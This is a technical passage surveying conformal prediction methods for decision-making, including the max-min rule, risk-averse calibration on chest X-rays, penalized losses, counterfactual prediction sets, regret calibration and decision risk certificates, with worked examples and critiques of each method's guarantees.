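In research on decision-making, the set usually contains outcomes instead of actions. An *outcome* is the unknown fact that determines how good each action is, such as the person's intent or a patient's disease. Calibration works as before, but uses the recorded outcome in place of the right action. It gives an outcome set $S(x)$ that contains the true outcome $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The machine then compares all its actions over the outcomes in the set.

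For the carrot, the outcome set contains both intents. The worst cost within it is 10 for A, 10 for B and 3 for C, so a machine that minimizes the worst cost picks C. Minimizing the worst cost is called the *max-min rule* because the version for utilities, where higher is better, maximizes the minimum utility.

Designers can turn an outcome set into an action set by listing the best action for each outcome in it. If the outcome set contains the true outcome, the list contains the optimal action, so the coverage guarantee carries over to the action set. However, C no longer appears after the conversion.

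### The utility a machine can promise

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask which kind of decision maker is well served by an outcome set and the max-min rule. Their answer is someone who wants to promise a level of utility and keep the promise with probability $1-\alpha$. Let $a(x)$ be the action in situation $x$, $u(a,y)$ its utility if the outcome is $y$, and $\nu(x)$ the promised level. The decision maker wants the highest average promise, $\mathbb{E}[\nu(X)]$, subject to

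$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In a single situation, the highest promise that can be made for an action is its *value at risk*, a measure from finance. With the carrot's two equally likely intents and $\alpha = 0.1$, the lowest limit that the robot's cost stays within at least 90% of the time is 10 for A and B and 3 for C, so this decision maker also chooses C.

The main theorem of Kiyani and colleagues compares two ways of making such decisions. One is to search over all policies and promises with full knowledge of the probabilities. The other is to design outcome sets with coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, then apply the max-min rule and promise the worst utility within the set. Both reach the same average promise, so a decision maker of this kind can work with a well-designed set without lowering that average.

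The proof converts each kind of solution into the other. Given a policy and its promises, define

$$S(x) = \{y : u(a(x),y) \ge \nu(x)\}.$$

The set contains every outcome for which $a(x)$ has at least the promised utility $\nu(x)$. It therefore contains the true outcome exactly when the promise holds, which gives it the required coverage. The max-min action's worst-case utility over the set is at least as high as that of $a(x)$, so it is also at least $\nu(x)$. If the set is empty, the designers add the outcome that allows the highest possible utility, which $\nu(x)$ cannot exceed. Conversely, suppose the machine starts with any sets that have the required coverage, chooses the max-min action for each set, and promises that action's worst-case utility over the set. The action then has at least the promised utility whenever the set contains the true outcome.

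That second half needs only coverage, so the guarantee holds for any valid outcome set. A badly designed set merely leads to low promises.

Kiyani and colleagues also show that the rule is the best response to a given collection of sets if nothing else is known about the data. They imagine an adversary who makes one situation certain, along with the outcome in its set that is worst for the chosen action. This argument only restricts what the machine does in the situation with the lowest promise. In other situations, the reason to follow the rule is that it allows the highest promise the set can support.

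*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* shows that a person who wants the highest *average* utility needs the probabilities of the outcomes, not just a set. Given a set with both carrot intents, the max-min rule selects C whether the odds are even or 80 to 20. But at 80 to 20 in favour of vegetables, A has an average loss of 2, compared with 3 for C.

### Spending coverage where it is cheap

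The theorem leaves open which sets to use. Kiyani and colleagues test their method on chest X-rays, with the following utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, antibiotics and quarantine each have a worst-case utility of 3, while more tests have a worst-case utility of 7. The max-min rule therefore selects more tests, which guarantees a utility of at least 7 if the true diagnosis is in the set.

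Suppose there are only two kinds of patient, equally common, and the required coverage is 94%. The probabilities in this example are made up, and for simplicity we assume they are correct.

| Condition | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Pneumonia | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| COVID-19 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Lung opacity | 0.01 | 0.03 |

For patient 1, a set with only "normal" covers 90% and allows a promise of 10 if the doctor takes no action. Covering more lowers the promise to 4, because the doctor then has to order tests. For patient 2, a set with only pneumonia covers 55% and allows a promise of 10. A set with all three illnesses covers 98% and allows a promise of 7, and the full set allows 4.

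The best combination covers patient 1 at 90% and patient 2 at 98%, so coverage averages exactly 94% and the promises average 8.5. Requiring 94% coverage for each patient would lower the promises to 4 and 7, an average of 5.5. The higher average disadvantages patients like patient 1, for whom the doctor breaks the promise 10% of the time.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single number, which works like a price for coverage, can find the best combination. In each situation, the machine chooses the coverage $t$ that maximizes

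$$\text{promise}(x,t) + \beta t.$$

Raising patient 1's coverage from 90% to 100% lowers utility by 6 units for a 0.10 gain in coverage, a rate of 60. Raising patient 2's from 55% to 98% lowers utility by 3 units for a 0.43 gain, a rate of about 7. Any value of $\beta$ between these two rates gives the combination above.

No single probability threshold could produce these sets, because they leave out pneumonia for patient 1, at 6%, but include lung opacity for patient 2, at 3%. Including lung opacity doesn't lower the promise for patient 2, because the doctor is already ordering tests, which are the best action for it. A threshold of 6% would keep "normal" and pneumonia for patient 1, and pneumonia and COVID-19 for patient 2. Those sets have the same average size as the best ones, but their promises are 4 and 7.

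In practice, the probabilities come from a model and may be wrong, so Kiyani and colleagues' Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC) calibrates $\beta$ on $n$ past examples. For each candidate outcome, RAC adds the candidate as an extra example and finds the lowest $\beta$ at which the sets cover at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the $n+1$ examples. It keeps the candidate if the set built with that $\beta$ contains it. Coverage then holds for exchangeable data however poor the model is, and a better model leads to higher guaranteed utility.

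### Results on X-rays and films

For the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues trained an image classifier on 70% of the COVID-19 Radiography Database, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They compared RAC with *best response*, which first applies a calibration step meant to make the model's probabilities reliable for decisions, then takes the action with the highest average utility under those probabilities. Best response had the highest average utility but chose no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With $\alpha = 0.02$, RAC chose no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. RAC also had a higher average utility than the max-min rule applied to three ordinary kinds of conformal set.

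The 60% figure reflects both a weak model and an incautious rule. Under the utility table, "no action" can beat "more tests" only if the model gives "normal" a probability above 7/13, or about 54%. The model must therefore have assigned most of the COVID-19 patients a higher probability of being healthy than of being ill. With a better classifier, a cautious rule would have fewer errors to correct.

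The other experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film is its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it is 0. The max-min rule therefore recommends a film only if the film's prediction set contains no rating below 3. With $\alpha = 0.05$, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than best response did, and RAC's average utility was 15% lower.

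### A penalty for outcomes outside the set

A guarantee that holds 90% of the time does not limit the loss in the other 10%. Suppose an action has a loss of 0 with probability 0.95 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.05. Someone who considers only the loss not exceeded 90% of the time would see a loss of 0, but the average loss is 50.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the outcome set but minimize the average loss. They assume that the set $S$ contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in the situation at hand and that nothing else is known. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the largest loss that action $a$ can cause for an outcome inside the set, and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the largest for an outcome outside it. The highest possible average loss is then

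$$L_S(a;\alpha) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\big).$$

To derive this, let $q$ be the true probability of the set. The average loss is at most $q\,\ell_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,\ell_{\text{out}}$. This is linear in $q$, so it is largest at one end of the range from $1-\alpha$ to 1, which is $q = 1-\alpha$ if the worst loss is outside the set and $q = 1$ otherwise. A distribution concentrated on the worst outcome inside the set and the worst one outside it reaches the bound.

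With $\alpha = 0.1$, the max-min rule and the penalized rule can disagree.

| Action | Worst loss inside | Worst loss outside | Penalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 100 | $3 + 0.1 \times 97 = 12.7$ |
| E | 8 | 20 | $8 + 0.1 \times 12 = 9.2$ |

The max-min rule chooses D because 3 is less than 8, but Wang and Dobriban's rule chooses E. The two rules agree when $\alpha$ is below 5/85, about 5.9%. At $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, the penalized losses are 7.85 for D and 8.6 for E, so both rules choose D.

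The max-min rule is reasonable when every failure beyond a certain point is equally bad, as with a delivery that is useless after a deadline, or when a safeguard such as insurance limits the damage. The penalized rule suits someone who bears the losses of many decisions, since a rare disaster then adds to the total. But it assigns the whole probability $\alpha$ to the worst outcome outside the set, however unlikely that outcome is. If the designers add an improbable outcome with a loss of 10,000 under E, the penalized loss of E rises to about 1,007, and the rule switches to D.

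The rule also assumes stronger coverage than conformal prediction provides. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that they derive it for sets that reach their coverage level in every situation, and then apply it to sets that reach that level only on average. For such sets, the penalized loss is not a guaranteed bound. Suppose an action has no loss if the outcome is inside the set. If the outcome is outside, the loss is 1,000 in half of all situations and 10 in the other half. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives an average loss of 50.5. But if all the misses fall in the half where the loss is 1,000, they make up 20% of cases there, and the true average loss is 100.

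### Testing everyone

Wang and Dobriban also design sets to suit their rule, using a method similar to RAC's, and call the result Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP). They repeated the X-ray experiment on 20 random splits of the data, with losses equal to 10 minus the utilities above. The penalty had little effect here. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss than RAC but left fewer sick patients untreated.

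They then multiplied the losses of severe mistakes by ten.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

RAC's losses rose sharply as $\alpha$ increased, while ROCP's stayed stable and came close to those of best response. Under ROCP, sick patients almost never went untreated.

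The loss table largely explains this success. If the set contains only "normal", doing nothing has a penalized loss of $100\alpha$, while ordering more tests has a loss of 6. The rule therefore tests even these patients once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.06. It also tests patients whose set contains only pneumonia, because antibiotics then have a penalized loss of $70\alpha$, or at least 4.2, against about 3.2 for tests. Tests also have the lower penalized loss for every other non-empty set, so ROCP orders tests for everyone above $\alpha = 0.06$. That may well be the right policy when testing has a small loss and missing an illness has a very large one, but it makes no use of the prediction sets.

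In a simplified driving task, Wang and Dobriban used street photographs in which the space ahead, to the left and to the right could each be free or occupied. The car could keep going, turn left, turn right or stop. A collision had a loss of 60. Stopping had a loss of 6 if the road ahead was free and 2 if it was blocked. Turning had a loss of 3, plus 2 if the road ahead was free.

The max-min rule and Wang and Dobriban's penalized rule can choose differently when the set contains two outcomes, one with the road ahead free and one with it blocked, and the sides are free in both. Within this set, the largest possible loss is 60 for keeping going, 6 for stopping and 5 for turning, so the max-min rule turns. If a car is beside the road, an outcome outside the set, the loss from turning can reach 65. The penalized loss of turning is therefore $5 + 60\alpha$, and Wang and Dobriban's rule stops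 as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 1/60, or about 1.7%. In the experiment, RAC's average loss began to rise at an $\alpha$ of around 0.03, whereas ROCP's remained stable. From the same value on, the penalized rule also did better than the max-min rule when both used the same ordinary conformal sets.

### When the action changes the outcome

A patient has pneumonia or doesn't, whichever treatment the doctor orders. But whether a customer buys something can depend on which email a shop sends, so there is no single outcome to predict before the choice. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action $a$ its own outcome $Y(a)$ and its own outcome set $S(x,a)$. The max-min rule becomes

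$$\pi(x) = \arg\max_a \min_{y \in S(x,a)} u(a,y).$$

Zheng and Jin point out that even if each action's sets cover that action's outcome 90% of the time, coverage may be lower for the action the rule selects. The rule favours sets that look promising, and some look promising because they miss the true outcome.

In an invented example, two treatments each give every patient a benefit of 5. For 10% of patients, the first treatment's set wrongly contains only 8. For a different 10%, the second treatment's set is wrong in the same way. All other sets contain only 5. Each treatment's sets are right for 90% of patients, but the rule picks the treatment with the 8 whenever there is one, so the chosen set is wrong for 20%. With $k$ actions, each with miscoverage rate $\alpha$, the share of patients whose chosen set is wrong can reach $k\alpha$.

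Zheng and Jin instead require coverage of the outcome that follows from the rule's own choice:

$$P\big(Y(\pi(X)) \in S(X,\pi(X))\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

*Policy-coupled coverage* applies only to the prediction set for the chosen action. It is circular in the sense that the sets determine the action and the action determines which set has to be right. This coverage is enough to guarantee utility, because the chosen action achieves at least the worst utility in its set whenever that set contains the outcome. The sets for the rejected actions can be wrong, so a doctor who reads the set for a treatment that the rule rejected gets no guarantee about it.

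The theorem of Kiyani and colleagues carries over, because the best sets with policy-coupled coverage allow the same average promise as a direct search over policies. Zheng and Jin also consider a stricter requirement, that the sets keep their coverage under every possible policy. They prove that this requirement does not lower the best achievable promise, which helps them derive the form of the best sets.

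Calibration is harder here than for X-rays because records show only the outcome of the action someone took. Zheng and Jin use a weighted form of conformal prediction in two stages. They tested it in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, where it achieved higher utility than existing approaches and maintained its coverage. Ignoring the outcome's dependence on the action harmed both coverage and utility.

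### Limiting an average loss

All these methods still calibrate the probability of a miss, and they account for the losses from errors when the machine chooses an action or designs a set. Conformal risk control, developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can include those losses in the calibration itself, as long as the loss never increases when the set grows.

For the sorting robot, the loss is zero if the set of actions contains the right bin, and otherwise it is the greatest harm a wrong bin could cause for that item, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dropping a bottle of pills among the toys counts as 1 and misplacing a vegetable as 0.1. Adding a bin to the set never increases this loss, so the method applies. If the robot asks a reliable person whenever its set contains more than one bin, its average harm from wrong actions stays within the limit.

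With 19 calibration items and a limit of 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most $20 \times 0.1 - 1 = 1$. In the earlier example with 19 scores, the five lowest were 0.12, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.52. Plain miscoverage allowed one miss and set the threshold at 0.34. If the four lowest scores belong to vegetables and the 0.52 to the pills, the threshold can rise to 0.52, because missing four vegetables gives a total loss of only 0.4. Any higher threshold would also miss the pills and bring the total to 1.4. At 0.52, the carrot's set contains only the vegetable bin, which scores 0.55, and the robot no longer asks about carrots.

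If the pills had scored 0.34 instead, the threshold would have stayed at 0.34, because missing both the pills and the vegetable that scored 0.12 would already give a weighted loss of 1.1. The weights therefore let the robot ask fewer questions only when the mistakes the model tends to make are harmless.

A limit on the average loss can treat frequent minor errors and rare serious ones as equally acceptable. A limit of 0.1 permits one disaster in every ten items, and it also permits a robot that misplaces a vegetable every time. A user who objects to either needs separate limits for minor and serious errors, which designers can test together just as they test limits on miscoverage and questions.

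Rare disasters also require many examples, because the method counts the unseen situation as the worst possible case. If a disaster is as bad as a thousand slips and the user accepts an average loss of one slip, calibration needs at least 999 examples before the robot can exclude anything.

### Calibrating on regret

*Regret* is how much worse an action is than the best one available. If the person wants the carrot with the vegetables, the regret is 0 for A, 3 for C and 10 for B. Unlike miscoverage, regret counts a compromise like C as a smaller error than B.

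Designers can use the smallest regret in the set as the loss for conformal risk control, since adding an action never raises it. This limits the average regret if a person reliably picks the best action in the set. The limit does not hold if the machine chooses the action. A set containing only C has a regret of 3, but if B is added and has a higher score, a machine that picks the highest-scoring action will choose B, with a regret of 10. The loss then rises as the set grows, which Learn then Test allows but conformal risk control does not.

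*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses regret as the score in ordinary conformal prediction. Its system steers a discussion among several language models that each hold a private clue and must find the right answer together. In each round, a controller proposes one of four interventions: challenging the leading answer, having a dissenting model explain its view, requesting new evidence, or bringing in a model that has said little. A fixed formula rates the state of the discussion, penalizing uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature agreement, and rewarding new evidence. An intervention's regret is how much worse the rating is after it than after the best alternative.

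Babu and colleagues record the regret of the controller's proposals in a set of calibration discussions. For each round $t$, they set a regret threshold $\varepsilon_t$ by applying the usual calibration rule to the discussions that reached that round. In a new discussion that reaches round $t$, the proposal's regret is at most $\varepsilon_t$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the regret exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the system instead carries out the intervention with the lowest regret.

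Suppose the four interventions would lead to ratings of 0.42, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.47, where lower is better, and the regret threshold is 0.10. Their regrets are 0.12, 0.05, 0 and 0.17. The system accepts the second intervention if the controller proposes it, but replaces the first or the fourth with the third.

The user chooses $\alpha$ but not the acceptable regret, so a poor controller produces a high threshold. Conformal risk control instead fixes the acceptable average in advance. The statistical guarantee also adds little for the interventions that the system carries out. To calculate the regret of one proposal, the system has to try all the interventions from the same point and compare the results, as Babu and colleagues acknowledge. It could then always take the best one, which would have zero regret and need no calibration. The threshold mainly determines how often the system keeps the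 controller's proposal.

Replacing a proposal also changes the rest of the discussion. The guarantee holds in later rounds only if the calibration discussions went through the same replacements, because otherwise their later states will not be exchangeable with those that arise in use.

Babu and colleagues tested the system with 12 language models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which the shared information favours a wrong answer and only the private clues together reveal the right one. They also tested it on group travel planning tasks. The system reached more correct decisions than discussions in which the models took turns or talked freely, and it communicated more efficiently. In some cases it did better than models that had all the clues from the start. The guarantee does not cover whether answers are correct, because low regret means only that one intervention improved the rating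 about as much as the best alternative would have.

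## Bounding the risk of a decision already chosen

So far, the user has set a limit on risk and received a set of actions. A planner who already has a decision, perhaps from an expert or an optimization program, instead wants to know how likely it is that another decision would have been better. To find out, the planner can fix a set and calculate the corresponding miscoverage level, a method called *inverse conformal prediction*.

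*Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called CREDO. For any decision $a$, CREDO returns a *certificate* $\hat\alpha(a)$, a number meant to be at least as large as the probability that $a$ is suboptimal.

### How CREDO computes a certificate

Let $c(a,y)$ be the cost of decision $a$ if the outcome is $y$. The outcomes under which $a$ is optimal form the region

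$$Y_a = \{y : c(a,y) \le c(b,y) \text{ for every other decision } b\}.$$

The decision is optimal exactly when the outcome lands in this region, so CREDO only has to bound the probability that it lands outside.

1. Train a generative model, which draws a possible outcome for each situation. For each of $n$ calibration examples, record the distance $L_i$ between the model's draw and the true outcome.
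2. Draw an outcome $\hat y$ for the new situation. If it lies outside $Y_a$, the certificate for this draw is 1.
3. Otherwise, grow a ball around $\hat y$ until it reaches the edge of the region, at a distance $d$.
4. Find the miscoverage level at which split conformal prediction would have given a ball of this radius:

$$1-\frac{\text{number of } L_i \le d}{n+1}.$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several draws and average the results.

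Suppose there are two decisions, A and B, and the outcome is the cost of B minus the cost of A, so A is better whenever the outcome is positive. If the model draws an outcome of 4, the ball around it runs from 0 to 8. If 16 of 19 calibration errors are at most 4, the certificate for A is $1 - 16/20 = 0.2$.

This ball leaves out every difference above 8, although A is better there too. If errors are equally likely in both directions, about half of the errors larger than 4 are harmless, so the certificate overstates the risk. The overstatement grows with the number of dimensions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a ball fills a shrinking share of the region.

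Suppose three more draws give differences of 6, 2 and −1. If 18 of the errors are at most 6 and 10 are at most 2, the certificates are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the average over all four draws is 0.45. Averaging makes the certificate steadier but doesn't change its expected value. The method uses draws instead of one best guess because the average outcome can be very untypical. If the difference is usually near −10 or near 10, its mean may be close to zero, at the edge of the region, where the certificate is close to 1.

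The distance $d$ is the hard part to compute. In a linear program, where costs and constraints are linear, some corner of the feasible region is always optimal. To find $d$ for a corner $a$, Zhou and colleagues take every other corner $b$, divide the difference in cost between $a$ and $b$ under $\hat y$ by the distance between them, and keep the smallest result. For other convex problems, they use a search that may miss the nearest point on the edge. If it does, it would overestimate $d$ and make the certificate too low.

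A compromise that is never optimal gets a certificate of 1, even if it is sensible. Leaving the carrot on the table is one example, since its loss is always 3 higher than that of the right bin. The longer version of the method therefore lets the user count a decision as acceptable if its loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best decision's. With $\epsilon = 3$, leaving the carrot on the table is acceptable for either person.

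### What the theorem promises

For exchangeable examples and a decision fixed in advance, the main theorem of Zhou and colleagues is

$$P(a \text{ is optimal}) \ge 1 - \mathbb{E}[\hat\alpha(a)].$$

The expectation is over calibration sets, situations and the model's draws, so a single certificate of 0.2 doesn't limit the risk to 20% in the situation at hand.

There is also a difficulty with the level itself. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage for a level chosen before anyone sees the data, whereas CREDO reads the level off the data. The theorem therefore uses a different radius, based on an *e-value*, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. Here the e-value compares the new error with the average of all $n+1$ errors:

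$$e = \frac{(n+1)L_{n+1}}{L_1 + \dots + L_{n+1}}.$$

By exchangeability, its average is 1. The ball at level $\hat\alpha$ misses the outcome only if $e \ge 1/\hat\alpha$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{miss}]}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le \mathbb{E}[e] = 1,$$

and this holds however the level depends on the data. The price is a larger certificate. In step 4, the formula becomes

$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + d}{(n+1)\,d},$$

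capped at 1. If the 19 errors in the example add up to 38, the certificate for A rises from 0.2 to $42/80$, or 0.525.

The theorem needs $P(\text{miss}) \le \mathbb{E}[\hat\alpha]$, which the last inequality for e-values does not yet establish. Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu (2026) say in the conference version of *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* that their proof uses a first-order Taylor approximation. The approximation matters because the stated bound can fail.

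Suppose that in four fifths of situations the model correctly predicts a cost difference of 100. In the remaining fifth it predicts 4, but the true difference is −1, so B is better. The errors are 0 and 5, and they average 1. With many calibration examples, the e-value certificate is close to the average error divided by the predicted difference $d$, so it is about 1% in the first kind of situation and 25% in the second. The certificates for A average 5.8%, yet A is suboptimal 20% of the time. Certificates based on the ordinary quantile average 4%.

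One version of the proof relies on the claim that knowing the level reveals nothing about how the new error ranks among the others. In this example the level does reveal the rank, because a certificate of 25% occurs only where the model is wrong. The longer version partly corrects for this by adding a penalty to the bound for the quantile radius, which measures how much the choice of level disturbs exchangeability. According to that version, the e-value radius needs no penalty, but the example contradicts this. The theorem is better read as an approximation that works when the distance to the edge is only weakly related to the size of the error.

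### Counting past outcomes

A planner can compute an exact bound on the risk of a fixed decision without a model. The planner counts the calibration outcomes under which the decision was suboptimal, adds 1, and divides by $n+1$, where $n$ is the total number of calibration outcomes. If the true risk is $r$, the bound averages $(nr+1)/(n+1)$, which is never below $r$. For example, if the decision was suboptimal under 3 of 19 calibration outcomes, the bound is 0.2.

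*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) generalizes the estimate to any bounded loss. Zhou and Zhu report a decision's risk using the left side of the condition that conformal risk control uses to choose a threshold. With regret as the loss, a planner can bound the average regret of a fixed decision.

Counting past outcomes gives the same answer in every situation, while CREDO's certificate changes with the model's prediction. This could be an advantage for CREDO, but its theorem covers only the average over situations, and even that guarantee can fail when the predictions vary as in the example above. Zhou and colleagues left situation-specific information out of their experiments, so counting would have been the natural baseline, but they did not include it.

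### Choosing the decision with the lowest certificate

The theorem doesn't cover the case where a planner computes a certificate for every option and then takes the option with the lowest one. The lowest of several estimates tends to be one that is too low by chance.

Suppose two plans are each best half the time, and there are 19 past outcomes. Certificates based on counting average 52.5% for either plan, which is above the true risk of 50%. But the lower of the two certificates averages only about 44%, so choosing the plan with the lower certificate understates the risk on average. More plans would make the problem worse. The e-value doesn't solve it, because it accounts for choosing a level for one decision but not for choosing among decisions.

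Zhou and colleagues warn of this selection bias in their conclusion and suggest choosing the decision on one part of the data and certifying it on another. Zhou and Zhu do this for a related problem, in which a planner using the max-min rule must decide how large to make the outcome set. Their method uses half of the calibration data to plot a curve of miscoverage against regret. The planner picks a point on the curve, then uses the other half to compute the final estimates. They prove that without this split, the estimate can fall short by up to the difference that selection creates between losses on old and new examples.

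The experiments covered four standard problems, including stock ordering and finding the shortest path. Three baselines that held miscoverage at 5% had high regret, while the points chosen from the curve came close to the best trade-off for the planner's stated preferences. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each part, and the estimated curve is less accurate when there are fewer calibration examples. In the stock-ordering problem with ten candidate set sizes, the average gap between the estimated and true curves was 0.19 with 10 calibration examples and 0.13 with 30.

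If the list of plans is short, the planner can use a bound that holds for all of them at once, without splitting the data. With 400 independent past outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 95% probability, the true risk of one fixed plan is at most 6.1 percentage points above its observed failure rate. For six plans at once, the margin is 7.7 points, and the bound still holds if the planner picks whichever plan looks best.

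*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) handles safety limits differently. It scores each calibration example by the smallest level at which the set excludes every decision that was unsafe in that example. Calibrating on these scores ensures that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set for a new situation contains no unsafe decisions, so the guarantee still holds if the planner looks at the whole set before choosing from it. The same method could limit regret if "unsafe" meant "more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best decision", although the set might then often be empty.

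### CREDO in simulations and on a power grid

Zhou and colleagues tested CREDO on two artificial linear programs, one with a triangular feasible region and one with an eight-sided one. They ran 20 trials with 100 draws per certificate and compared CREDO with two simpler versions. One replaced the draws with a single mean prediction. The other reported the share of draws for which the decision was not optimal, without conformal correction.

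CREDO and the single-prediction version gave certificates at or above the true risk for every decision in all 20 trials. The uncorrected version did so in only about half of the trials. These results support the method in practice but don't test the theorem, because all the experiments used the ordinary quantile radius and the theorem is about the e-value radius.

CREDO also gave more decisions a certificate below 1 than the single-prediction version did, and the count grew with the number of draws. This is a lenient measure of success, because one favourable draw in a hundred is enough to bring the average below 1, and a planner would learn little from a certificate of 0.995.

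The second experiment used CREDO to choose the decision with the lowest certificate. Zhou and colleagues ranked each chosen decision by how often it was optimal in the test data, with rank 1 for the decision that was optimal most often. The table gives average ranks, using the middle level of randomness for the artificial problems.

| Method | Triangular problem | Eight-sided problem | Power grid |
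|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Predict the average outcome, then optimize | 2.76 | 3.36 | 1.75 |
| Robust optimization | 2.98 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Prediction model trained with a decision-based loss (SPO+) | 2.68 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Prediction model trained through the optimizer | 1.83 | 3.96 | 1.92 |

The measure favours CREDO, which looks for the decision most likely to be optimal, while the other methods aim for low cost. In the triangular problem with little randomness, three of the four competitors always chose the top-ranked decision, while CREDO's choices had an average rank of 1.75.

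The power-grid data cover more than 1,700 solar panel installations in Indianapolis between 2010 and 2024. A utility wants to upgrade at most two of four substations so that new panels don't exceed their capacity. CREDO's preferred plan was to upgrade substations A and C, but it only tied with the simplest competitor in the ranking. Zhou and colleagues had no figures for costs and penalties, so they set each to one unit, and they used the historical average monthly increase as each substation's capacity limit. They calibrated on eight months at a time, so the quantile formula can't give a certificate below 1/9, or 11%, however safe a plan is.

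### Bounding the gap instead of the probability

Like miscoverage risk, the probability of being suboptimal doesn't depend on the size of the errors. Two routes can both be one second slower than the best on average and still have very different probabilities of being suboptimal. A route that is one second slower on every trip is suboptimal 100% of the time. If a route is instead 1,000 seconds slower on one trip in a thousand and the fastest on all the others, it is suboptimal only 0.1% of the time.

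*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) bounds this average regret under the name *optimality gap*. The method learns from past decisions instead of past outcomes, and it recommends new decisions, whereas CREDO assesses a given one. The motivating example is a ride-hailing company that knows which routes drivers took but not how they weighed one road against another. A suggested route should be fast, but drivers should also see it as good, or they will ignore it.

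The company estimates a vector of road costs from part of the data. For each route in the rest of the data, it finds the cost vector closest in angle to this estimate that would make the route optimal. It then calibrates one angle wide enough to include such a vector for the desired share of these routes. The resulting cone of cost vectors has at least the chosen probability of containing one that makes the next driver's route optimal. The company recommends the route whose worst-case cost over the cone is lowest.

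Lin, Delage and Chan bound the average gap under both the true costs and the costs as drivers perceive them. The bounds grow with the angle, with the difference between true and average perceived costs, and with how widely the cost vectors that explain a single decision can vary. They also require the cone to explain the next decision with probability 1, but calibration with $N$ validation examples can guarantee a probability of at most $N/(N+1)$. The coverage guarantee for a cone calibrated at, say, 90% is therefore not enough to guarantee the bounds on the gap.

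In simulations with 1,000 decision makers, the method reduced the true gap by 20% to 30% for shortest paths, compared with recommending the best route for a single estimated cost vector. For a knapsack problem (choosing valuable items within a weight budget), it reduced the true gap by 40% to 57%. The perceived gap fell by 15% to 23% for shortest paths and by 14% to 20% for the knapsack problem. With only 160 past decisions in the shortest-path problem, the method had no advantage, because splitting them left too few for both estimation and calibration. Performance improved quickly as the coverage target rose to 50%, then levelled off or worsened slightly, so the best target was well below the near-certain coverage that the bound assumes.

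## Average guarantees, particular cases and changing conditions

A robot can meet a miscoverage limit of 15% and still fail in every situation of a certain kind. Suppose that 90% of situations are easy, with a miscoverage risk of 5%, and the other 10% are hard, with a risk of 100%. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%,$$

which is within the limit. If the hard situations all come from one household in ten, the people in those households have a robot whose prediction sets never contain the right action. A calibration-conditional guarantee doesn't help them, because the risk it limits is still an average over situations.

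Vovk found a milder version of this in a collection of 4,601 messages, some of them spam. He calibrated on 999 messages with a miscoverage limit of 5%, tested on 1,000 others, and repeated this for eight random splits. The sets omitted the right label for 5.75% of all messages on average, but for 3.64% of the ordinary email and 9.06% of the spam.

### Why no method can cover every situation

Vovk proves that, without further assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that the limit holds in every individual situation. He adapts a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, who argued in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) that average coverage is not enough for good prediction sets.

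Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every table the sorting robot might see, whatever the distribution. Suppose also that at some tables it leaves out the toy bin for more than 10% of possible calibration sets. These two assumptions lead to a contradiction:

1. Pick some of these tables that are together so rare that a calibration set almost certainly contains none of them.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only in that the toy bin is always right at these rare tables.
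3. Calibration sets look almost the same in both worlds, so in the second world the method still leaves out the toy bin at the rare tables more than 10% of the time.
4. The toy bin is always right there, so coverage is below 90%.

The method must therefore keep the toy bin, like every other bin, with at least 90% probability at practically every table. With five bins, the average set then contains at least 4.5 of them, as many as if the model's scores were pure noise. A robot can reach this minimum by ignoring the table and keeping all five bins 90% of the time and no bins the other 10% of the time.

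The proof requires every exact situation to have zero probability, which is realistic for camera images. If a situation does recur, designers can calibrate on past cases of it. They can also assume that similar situations have similar right answers, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

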